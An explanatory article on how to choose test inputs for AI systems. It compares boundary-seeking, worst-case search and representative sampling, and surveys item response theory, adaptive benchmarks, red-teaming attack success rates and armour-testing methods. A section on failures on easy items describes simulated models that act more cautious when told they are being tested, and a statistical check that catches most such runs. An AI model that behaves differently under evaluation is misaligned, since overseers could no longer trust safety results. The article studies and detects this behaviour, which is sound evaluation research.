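# Testing AI at the edge of competence: boundary-seeking compared with worst-case search

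## Three ways to choose test inputs

People who build, buy or regulate an AI system test it by giving it inputs and judging the outputs. An input may be an exam question, a photograph to label, a programming task or a request for help with a crime. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to choose some, and their choice limits what they can learn from the results.

AI researchers have borrowed from two older traditions that differ on how to choose test inputs. Designers of educational tests favour questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of answering correctly, because the answers tend to carry the most Fisher information, meaning they narrow the estimate of the person's ability fastest. Security testers look for whatever breaks a system most reliably or does the most damage.

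### Success probability and the three aims

All three ways of choosing test inputs can be described using success probability, written p, which is the chance that a system handles a given input correctly or safely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines p for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The definition holds fixed the agent, the task and the grader, which is whatever marks an attempt as a pass or a fail. Then p is the average result over all the attempts the agent might make, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Running the task again can change the outcome but not p. Swapping the agent or the grader can change p, so p depends on more than the task.

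Representative sampling estimates how often a system fails by drawing test inputs at random from those that will turn up in use. The overall success rate is the average of p, the chance of passing each task, weighted by how often the task comes up. Milletarì and Kundu give a toy case in which an agent passes one task 20% of the time and another 80% of the time. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, overall success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the mix is reversed, the same agent scores 0.65. They point out that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

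Boundary-seeking means choosing inputs whose p is near one half. It suits a tester who wants to know roughly where the system begins to fail. For example, an agent might solve ten-minute tasks almost always, one-hour tasks half the time and day-long tasks never. Boundary-seeking finds the one-hour tasks, but the agent's first occasional failures occur on shorter tasks that it nearly always solves.

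Worst-case search means choosing inputs to make failure as likely or as severe as possible. A single failure is enough to show that the system can fail, but it is much harder to show that no input can make it fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as one difficulty that teams who attack AI systems to test them sometimes miss vulnerabilities, so testers who find no failures may only have tried the wrong inputs.

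Engineers who test aircraft and driverless cars in simulation divide the work in a similar way. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish estimating the probability of failure, which is what representative sampling does, from falsification, the search for any one failure. A third task, finding the failure most likely to occur in real conditions, combines elements of both. They don't list boundary-seeking as a separate task. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the wider field, concludes that neither typical inputs nor deliberate probing for failures is right for every evaluation, and recommends choosing by purpose.

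### What "about half the time" can mean

Boundary-seeking needs a value of p for each input, and testers obtain one in ways that can disagree about the very same input.

The most literal way to estimate p is to run one model on one input many times and count the outcomes. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers to a fixed prompt vary. But counting is slow. If the true p is 0.5, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of 16 percentage points, and it takes a hundred runs to reduce that to 5 points. If a system always produces the same output for the same input, every p is either 0 or 1, so no input has a p of 0.5 in this sense.

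"Half" can also be a success rate predicted by a statistical model. Item response theory is a family of models that predict a test-taker's chance of success on an item (one question, prompt or task) from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers fit such a model to the answers of many people or AI models, then use it to find the items that a test-taker of a given ability should have an even chance of getting right.

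That prediction may not describe how one test-taker would do on repeated runs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe two ways to set up the theory. One treats each test-taker's ability as a fixed unknown, and the other treats test-takers as random draws from a population. On the population view, an item could have a success rate of one half because half of the test-takers at some level of ability always get it right and the other half never do, so none of them would have a success rate of one half on repeated runs. Conversely, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, warn that querying one model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its score but cannot replace testing many models, because it does not create new test-takers.

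A fitted 50% point can also come from testing one model on many tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, fits a curve for each AI agent that relates its chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR says the meaning of a two-hour horizon is "somewhere in between" the agent being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each one.

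Another way is to choose inputs by the classifier's own confidence. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, and its decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction changes. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) describes a popular method that picks the inputs about which the current classifier is least certain, which usually lie close to that boundary. With two classes, these are the inputs where its confidence is near 50%. But a classifier that gives a photograph 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog" will ordinarily output "cat" on every run, so its success probability on that photograph is 1 if the animal is a cat and 0 if it is a dog.

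Confidence may not match the success rate across many inputs either. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) estimates calibration error, the gap between confidence and how often the classifier is right, separately from uncertainty. Takayama and Shimizu make the related point that the probability a language model assigns to the correct option as its next word may differ from the chance that a system that reasons first will reach the correct answer.

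### What "worst" can mean

Suppose a chatbot always gets a certain crossword clue wrong, so its success probability p on that clue is 0, but the error harms no one. The same chatbot recommends a lethal drug dose in one reply out of 1,000 to some medical question, where p is 0.999. The medical question is the one to worry about, and a search for the most severe outcome would select it, whereas a search for the lowest p would select the crossword clue.

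A tester may also look for any failure, however minor, which is called falsification. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Two planes 490 feet apart at the same height break the rule, and so do two planes that collide. To tell these failures apart, a tester needs a graded measure, such as the closest distance between the planes, or a score that is positive while the system follows the rule and becomes more negative the worse the violation.

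How often a bad outcome occurs is a separate question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, distinguish the range of inputs that can produce harmful outputs from the probability that a particular input will. They call this probability the query's risk. If p is the probability of success, and success means a harmless output, the risk is 1 − p. Even a small risk matters when a model is heavily used. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average.

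Whichever meaning a tester picks, a finite search finds only the worst input among those it tried. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) calls this the "evaluation worst case", since no finite number of queries can compute the true worst case. Finding one failure also reveals little about other failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

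### A pool of 10,000 inputs

A made-up pool shows how far apart the aims can lead. Assume that users send each of its 10,000 inputs equally often.

| Kind of input | Number | Chance of failure per run | Expected failures, one run each | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Borderline | 500 | 1 in 2 | 250 | 0.25 |
| Unanswerable: no correct answer exists | 499 | Certain | 499 | 0 |
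| Looks easy, causes a severe failure | 1 | Certain | 1 | 0 |

Running every input once should produce 759 failures, a rate of about 7.6%. Representative sampling can estimate that rate with fewer runs. With 1,000 random inputs run once each, the estimate will usually be within 1.6 percentage points of the true rate.

By Milletarì and Kundu's formula, the variance of the estimate is (τ² + w/N)/M, where M is the number of inputs, N the number of runs on each, τ² the variance of p from one input to another, and w the average of p(1−p). In this pool τ² is about 0.057 and w about 0.013, so most of the remaining error comes from differences between inputs. Running each of the 1,000 inputs a hundred times instead of once would only cut the standard error from 0.84 points to 0.75. Using the extra runs on new inputs would reduce it far more.

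The 7.6% failure rate is accurate but leaves out most of the useful detail. About two thirds of the failures come from questions that nobody could answer, and without those questions the rate is 2.7%. The sample of 1,000 has a one-in-ten chance of including the severe input, which would then be counted as just one of about 76 failures.

Boundary-seeking returns the 500 borderline inputs. It scores each input by p(1−p), which researchers who choose training tasks call learnability. This score peaks at p = 0.5, so the borderline inputs score much higher than the rest. A tester does not need to know p exactly to find them. Running every input ten times and keeping those that pass between three and seven times would catch about 445 of the 500 and almost certainly nothing else. The severe input scores zero, the lowest possible score, as do the unanswerable ones. Better estimates of p would not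 change this, because they would only make it more certain that the input always fails and that boundary-seeking should leave it out.

Worst-case search for the lowest p also returns 500 inputs: the 499 unanswerable ones and the severe one. Only the severe one matters, and the pass rates don't distinguish it from the rest. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 500 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If a tester drew inputs at random and stopped at any failure, the chance that the failure was the severe one would be 1 in 759. Ranking by severity would put the severe input first, if the grader scores severity and the search tries that input even though it looks easy.

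The obvious fix is to check that test items are valid. *HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a search for harder test cases by requiring each new version to keep the expected answer and stay realistic. A check that removed all 499 unanswerable inputs would leave worst-case search with only the one input that matters. Representative sampling also needs valid items, especially when failures are rare. METR (2026) warns that measuring 99% reliability requires the share of mislabelled tasks to be far below 1%. Bad items can also end up in the borderline group, for instance when a question has two defensible answers and the grader accepts only one.

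At a million requests a day, this system would fail about 25,000 times on borderline inputs and 100 times on the severe input. Which number matters depends on the safety claim, which is the statement about the system's risk that the tester wants the results to support.

### Red-teaming and attack success rate

Much worst-case search on AI systems is called red-teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers often write the attacks by hand or have another AI model write them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to using the word for all AI testing, because red-teaming is only one phase of it.

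Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate two uses of red-teaming. It can provide an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour that nobody had foreseen, or it can produce a measurement, usually an attack success rate. They observe that published rates generally give the share of attack goals that the attacker achieved, though the name suggests the share of attempts that succeeded. A goal might be to obtain a phishing website, and the attacker may try many times for each goal.

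If each of the 10,000 inputs in the pool is a goal, and a goal counts as achieved when the system fails at least once in K runs, the probability of achieving it is 1 − p^K. The attack success rate is then 7.6% with one run per goal, 10.9% with ten, and 67% with a thousand. The last figure is so high because, after a thousand runs each, the system has failed at least once on most of the routine inputs. The system is the same in each case, and the share of attempts that succeed stays at 7.6%. An attack success rate means little without a statement of what it counts and how many attempts each goal received.

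The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether each one worked. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other.

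## Adaptive tests that match questions to ability

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. A pupil who gets a question on fractions right receives a harder one, and a pupil who gets it wrong receives an easier one, so neither spends long on questions they are almost certain to get right or wrong. Educational testers have worked this way for decades. AI researchers use the method mainly to save money. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items that yields one score, can contain thousands of items, and each needs an answer from the model and often a grade from a judge.

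### Why an even chance carries the most information

Most adaptive tests of language models use the two-parameter model from item response theory or a close relative. It predicts the success probability P from the test-taker's ability, the item's difficulty and the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 50% whatever the item's slope, a. When ability is one unit above difficulty, P is 73% for an item with a = 1 and 88% for one with a = 2.

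To see how much one answer reveals, write x = 1 for a correct answer and x = 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the answer's probability is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P). Its slope with respect to ability shows which way the answer pulls the ability estimate, and how hard. Since P rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), the slope simplifies to a(x − P). A correct answer therefore pulls the estimate up by a(1 − P), and a wrong one pulls it down by aP. At the test-taker's true ability the pulls cancel out on average, and the Fisher information is their variance:

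Fisher information = a²P(1 − P)

Apart from the factor a², this is the learnability score again, which peaks at P = 0.5. On an item with a = 1 and P = 0.99, a correct answer barely changes the ability estimate because it was expected. A wrong answer would change the estimate a lot, but has only a 1% chance of happening.

Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For items with a = 1, this gives the following.

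| Chance of success on each item | Information per item | Standard error after 25 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2.01 | 632 |

With a standard error of 0.4, an item with an estimated P of 50% could easily have a true P anywhere from 40% to 60%. With a standard error of 2.0, the range is 12% to 88%, so the estimate is almost useless. The easy test is even less informative than its standard error of 2.0 suggests, because there is a 78% chance that the test-taker gets all 25 easy items right, and in that case the answers alone set no upper limit on ability.

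Test items don't need to have exactly a 50% chance of being answered correctly. Items with an 80% chance still provide about two thirds as much information as items at 50%.

### Where the half rule gives way

Because information is proportional to a², a steep item can be more informative than a flatter one even when its P is further from one half. An item with a = 2 and P = 0.9 provides 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 units of information, compared with 0.25 for an item with a = 1 and P = 0.5. The steeper item provides more than 0.25 until its P passes about 0.93, after which its information drops quickly. When ability is three units above the difficulty of both items, the item with a = 1 provides more than four times as much information as the one with a = 2.

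Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) that discrimination, a, varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. Information depends on the square of a, so items with the same P can differ a hundredfold in information, whereas moving from P = 0.5 to P = 0.9 reduces it by less than a factor of three. Choosing items for an adaptive test of a language model therefore depends at least as much on how sharply they discriminate as on how close P is to 0.5.

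Lucky guesses move the best P itself. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use a three-parameter model, which adds a floor c, the chance that even a very weak test-taker answers correctly:

P = c + (1 − c)L, where L = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Fisher information is the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P), which here equals a²(1 − c)L²(1 − L)/P. For a question with four options, c is 0.25 and the information peaks when L is 0.577, which makes P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.577 = 0.68. The most informative question is therefore one the test-taker answers correctly about 68% of the time.

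The reason is clearer if L is treated as the chance of knowing the answer and c as the chance of guessing it otherwise. A third of the correct answers are then lucky guesses at P = 0.5, compared with only about 15% at P = 0.68. Guessing also makes every question less informative. The best four-option question with a = 1 provides 0.155 units of information instead of 0.25, so reaching a standard error of 0.4 takes about 40 questions instead of 25.

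### The adaptive loop, step by step

Testers first calibrate the test by running many models on every item and fitting the items' difficulties and discriminations to the results. Truong, Tu and colleagues did this in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, using 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from HELM, Stanford's public framework for evaluating language models. They used the Rasch model, a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. On results held back from the fitting, the Rasch model gave the correct answer a higher predicted probability of being correct than the wrong answer in about 83% of pairs.

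Calibration takes a lot of work at the start. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, estimate that their own version saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset. Calibration can also go wrong when there are few models to learn from, because an item may look sharply discriminating by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, using one to pick the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items and the other to check them. The items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination, but 76% when the researchers added assumptions that discouraged extreme values.

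Next the tester assigns the new model a provisional ability estimate, usually zero, the centre of the scale. The software computes every item's Fisher information at that ability and picks the item with the most. The model answers, the software updates the estimate, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose every item has a = 1, and the tester assumes before testing that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. A correct answer raises the ability estimate to 0.40, which becomes the difficulty of the second item. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate drops to 0.07, which becomes the difficulty of the third. After two answers the standard error has fallen from 1 to 0.82, and later answers move the estimate less and less.

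Li and colleagues vary the selection step by choosing at random among the five most informative items, so that the test doesn't rely too much on one type of question. They stop the test once the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, but always use between 30 and 500 items. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark of 5,600 items, their test used 41 items on average and came within 0.157 units of the ability estimated from all the usable items.

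Testers with other goals may stop at a different point or choose different items. Balkır and colleagues want to rank models, so they stop comparing a pair once they are confident which model is better, and use the remaining tests on pairs that are close in ability. A tester who only needs to know whether a model clears a pass mark would choose items with difficulty near the pass mark instead of near the model's ability.

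An adaptive test keeps moving towards questions that the model gets right about half the time. A strong model and a weak one may therefore both answer roughly half their questions correctly, so the raw share of correct answers no longer shows which is better. Testers have to report the estimated ability instead, or use the fitted statistical model to estimate what the score on the full benchmark would have been.

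### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested the loop on language models still in training. They took 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved versions) from each of six openly published models and ran them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. They used public results from 102 other models for calibration. In total, they covered 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

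The evaluation of Fluid Benchmarking separates the effect of how answers are scored from the effect of how questions are chosen. One baseline used random questions and reported the share answered correctly. Another also used random questions but converted the answers into an ability estimate. Fluid Benchmarking estimated ability too, but chose the questions adaptively.

The researchers checked whether a short test measured a real skill by using it to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 20.0 places for random questions scored by accuracy, 14.1 for random questions scored by ability, and 10.1 for adaptive questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Most of the improvement came from scoring by ability, and choosing questions adaptively added little when the test was long.

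Adaptive choice helped more with steadiness. A training team wants a score that rises smoothly as the model learns, without jumping between checkpoints. The researchers measured these jumps with an index on which lower is better. Fifty random questions gave 19.1 when scored by accuracy and 15.7 when scored by ability, while 50 adaptive questions gave 6.5. Adaptive questions were still steadier at 500 questions, where the figures were 10.2, 10.9 and 4.9 in the same order.

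The method also avoided faulty questions. In a 100-question test on MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, while adaptive selection included 0.01. Strong models do no better than weak ones on a question with a wrong answer key, so its fitted discrimination is low and the software rarely picks it, even if no one has found the mistake.

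That protection is weaker at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues note that every item no calibration model solved receives the same maximum difficulty. If a new model is stronger than every calibration model, the loop soon reaches those items and can't separate hard ones from very hard ones, or from ones with no correct answer. The researchers recommend regular recalibration. This limitation matters more for today's leading models than for the training checkpoints in the study, most of which came from models with about seven billion parameters.

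A fixed test length was wasteful too. In one training run, the researchers stopped each HellaSwag test once it was precise enough to separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The tests needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### An agent that changes from day to day

Public benchmarks compare many different models, but a company often wants to test successive versions of one system. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an AI agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They collected 574 past runs over 52 days, calibrated on the first 287, and tried to reproduce the pass rates of the other 287 using only some of the questions.

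The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points. The fixed subset contains questions spread evenly from easy to hard. The adaptive method with one ability is the Rasch version.

| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
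| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With up to 50 questions, the simple adaptive test did worse than choosing questions at random. It predicted the results of all the skipped questions from a single estimated ability, and She and Lin suggest that one ability does not describe the agent well. Their better version estimates several abilities for each run. A question's score still includes the factor P(1 − P), but it is also multiplied by the remaining uncertainty about the abilities the question draws on. The test will therefore skip a question with exactly a 50% chance of success if earlier questions have already measured the same abilities.

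Unlike the simple version, the better version also lets questions differ in how discriminating they are, so the comparison doesn't show that modeling several abilities explains the whole improvement. She and Lin didn't test a version with one ability and varying discrimination, which would have separated the two effects.

They also tried reusing old results. If the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed a question in the previous week, they assumed it would do so again and ran only the other questions. At the most aggressive setting, the agent ran about 20% of the questions, mostly ones with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. The estimated pass rate was then off by 7.36 points, against 2.94 for a random sample of about the same size. Some of this error comes from crude rounding, since a question the agent had passed 70% of the time counted as a certain pass. The borderline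 questions still ranked the runs almost as well as the random sample did, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.91.

She and Lin put the fixed subsets into use, although the better adaptive method was more accurate. Everyone runs the same questions, so developers can see which results changed, and the questions can run in parallel. The subsets also worked without recalibration on 299 runs from five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error on those runs was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for randomly chosen questions. The study measured average errors and rankings, not release decisions, so it doesn't show how often a partial test would miss a harmful change or block a good one.

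### Six safety benchmarks

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies Fluid Benchmarking to safety. It counts a safe response as a correct answer, so "ability" means a model's tendency to respond safely. A difficult item is one that even fairly safe models tend to fail.

For each benchmark, the researchers held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and compared the ten models' ranking on a short test with their ranking on the full benchmark. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the shortest test at which the adaptive method reached 0.90 or, for SafetyBench, the length at which the researchers gave up looking.

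| Benchmark | Models | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive agreement | Best random agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

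AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, yet six items chosen by the adaptive method were enough to rank ten models in nearly the same order as all 5,694 items. By about 50 items, still under 1% of the benchmark, random selection did as well as the adaptive method. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset rather than to a weakness in the method, because AIR-Bench has few sharply discriminating items and the adaptive method soon uses them up.

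On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, random choice did as well as the adaptive method. The researchers suggest that the models differ too little on it for adaptive selection to help. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) also used HELM's results in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, but found that HarmBench was the only one of four similar datasets with enough variation between models to analyse, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and did find an advantage for the adaptive method. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 items, though, random choice matched or beat the adaptive method on five of their eight benchmarks.

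The adaptive method did worse on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on safety. Random selection reached an agreement of 0.90 after about 556 items, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000. The adaptive method had been ahead at 19 items, with 0.71 against 0.46. One likely cause is too little calibration data. With ten of the 29 models held out, only 19 remained to estimate two parameters for each of more than 11,000 items, so many items probably looked more informative than they were.

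#### What agreement leaves out

Agreement measures only the order of the models. If all ten became ten times as likely to help with a harmful request but kept the same order, a short test could score exactly as well. A high correlation also allows some differences in order. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down a list of ten leaves a correlation of 0.94, higher than the 0.91 in the table.

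The study also reports that ability estimates can separate models whose safety scores bunch near the top. On Anthropic Red Team, a collection of attacks written by people, 67 of the 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two of these models had raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 but differed by almost five units in estimated ability.

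That spread depends on few unsafe responses. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 of them and 0.999 means one. When P is close to 1, P(1 − P) is almost equal to 1 − P, so with a = 1 the information from the whole benchmark roughly equals the expected number of failures. If that number is one, the answers alone determine a model's ability only to within about one unit either way, and one wrong verdict from the judge could double the failure count. The ability scale makes the difference between the models easier to see, but it doesn't add evidence. Stewart and colleagues judged this dataset too saturated for their analysis because almost every model passed almost every item.

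Spagliardi and colleagues also built static subsets, short lists of items to reuse for every model. They first discarded any item whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less, meaning that about 99% or more of the models got the same result. The study had so few models that this removed only the items on which all of them agreed. But most of the selection methods then favoured items that split the models, so an item that one model in 80 failed had little chance of making the list. This is sensible for ranking models, but in safety testing it can discard the most worrying result in the dataset. The input in the earlier pool of 10,000 that looked easy and caused a severe failure might be such an item, which one model fails badly and every other model handles.

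The authors concede several of these limits. They say that item parameters describe the group of models they tested and are not fixed properties of the items, and that reducing graded verdicts to "safe" or "unsafe" discards severity. They present the results as evidence that the method is useful, not as a final assessment. They also argue that testers can use what they save by skipping redundant items to run a wider range of benchmarks. This answers the complaint about narrow coverage if testers do so and the added benchmarks contain the failures that matter.

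### Is there one "safety ability"?

All of this assumes that a single number can describe how safe a model is. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves doubt this. They write that a model might resist direct requests for harm and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

If the assumption fails, so does the half rule. One model might refuse every request for a phishing email but recite any copyrighted song on demand, while another does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of request, each would score 50%. A statistical model fitted with a single ability might predict that both have a 50% chance of passing every item, even though each always passes one kind and always fails the other.

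HarmBench contains both kinds. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models, some with one ability and some with several, to the results of 81 language models on 398 of its items. They then compared how well the statistical models predicted held-out results, using log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and is lower for better ones. The two-parameter model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.470, and the best one-ability model had 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had 0.258.

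Much of that gap comes from the copyright items. Whether an AI model reproduces a song probably depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and the copyright ability correlated only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. When the researchers removed the copyright items, a statistical model with two abilities still did slightly better, at 0.278 against 0.293, so a single ability is a tolerable approximation for the remaining items.

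A single ability score is a poor summary of how models perform across different benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated models' ability on each of their eight benchmarks, then looked for underlying traits that would explain which scores rose and fell together. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but warned that the names only summarise statistical patterns. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model could therefore raise its "safety ability" on HarmBench by refusing more requests of every kind.

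*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in September 2026, extends the analysis to tests of reasoning. Ai2 fitted a statistical model with several abilities to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them about safety. The researchers did not specify which benchmarks belonged together. The analysis found two main abilities, which they identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time they repeated it. This gives some support to the idea of a general safety ability, but not to the idea that every safety benchmark measures it.

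BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but its scores followed reasoning much more closely than safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any stereotype can matter. A low score may partly mean that the model confused the people in the questions. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts measured mostly safety, while the harmless prompts mixed in with them measured mostly reasoning. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions had much less to do with safety than its other questions, which agrees with Stewart and colleagues.

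WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and a "safe" result means that the model did not give the right answer. Ai2 found that models with stronger reasoning got lower safety scores on it. The WMDP ranking that Spagliardi and colleagues recovered from 78 items therefore probably reflects largely how little the models know. That can be useful for judging risk, but it does not measure how a model behaves when someone asks for help.

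### Failures on easy items

Item response theory can also expose odd behaviour, such as acting more safely when a model detects a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to the model's weakest category of harm or to items with a trigger phrase. They then checked how probable each pattern of answers was, given the model's estimated ability. A pattern is very improbable if the model refuses requests that most models get wrong but complies with requests that most models refuse.

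When set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution everywhere, because such a model looks like a strict ordinary model. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest.

The check used all 196 usable direct requests in HarmBench, including easy ones. It would not work on a test made up only of items where P is 0.5, because right and wrong answers are then equally probable, so every pattern of answers is equally likely. A failure stands out only on an item the model should almost certainly have passed, and an adaptive test leaves those items out.

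## From the halfway point to rare failures

People mostly rely on a system for the easy inputs that an adaptive test skips, so they also want to know how easy an input must be for the system to fail only 1 time in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Can a tester work that out from the 50% point?

Engineers who test explosives and armour have worked on this problem since the 1940s. To test armour, they fire projectiles at different speeds and record whether each one goes through. V50 is the speed at which half of them go through, and V10 is the lower speed at which one in ten does. If success means that the armour holds, the success probability p is 0.5 at V50 and 0.9 at V10. Each shot damages the sample, and most tests use fewer than 20 shots.

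A typical requirement for armour is a V50 above 2,300 feet per second, but a soldier wearing it would rather know the speed below which almost no projectiles get through.

### The up-and-down method

The up-and-down method dates from the 1940s. *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (Oron, 2007) describes how researchers still use it to measure how sensitive explosives are to shock, how faint a sound people can hear and how much anaesthetic a patient needs.

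The tester picks a fixed step, such as 75 feet per second, and fires the first shot at the best guess of V50. Each later shot is one step slower if the previous projectile went through the armour and one step faster if the armour stopped it. For example, if a shot at 2,400 feet per second goes through, the next is fired at 2,325, and if the armour stops that one, the third is fired at 2,400 again. After the last shot, the tester fits a curve to all the results and reads V50 from it.

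The shots gather around V50 because the rule keeps pushing them back. At high speeds most shots go through, so the next one is slower, and at low speeds the reverse happens. Oron gives the exact condition for the long run: steps up from one speed to the next must be as frequent as steps back down. If F is the chance that a shot goes through, then

share of shots at one speed × (1 − F there) = share at the next speed up × F there

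The table applies this condition to armour with a V50 of 2,400 feet per second, a step of 75, and a normal curve with a standard deviation of 75.

| Speed (feet per second) | Chance of going through | Long-run share of shots |
|---|---|---|
| 2,175 | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 2,250 | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| 2,325 | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| 2,400 | 50% | 41.9% |
| 2,475 | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| 2,550 | 97.7% | 4.0% |
| 2,625 | 99.87% | 0.1% |

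About 92% of the shots are within one step of V50. A test of 40 shots would include only one or two at 2,250, and the chance that any of those would go through is roughly 4%. Any estimate of rare failures from this test therefore comes from the fitted curve.

The US Department of Defense recognises this limit in the Langlie procedure, a related method that also concentrates its trials near the middle. Christensen (2024) notes in *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* that the department's protocol allows testers to use the procedure only for the 50% point, and that practical safety decisions usually depend on the 1% or 99% point.

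### Measuring the slope as well

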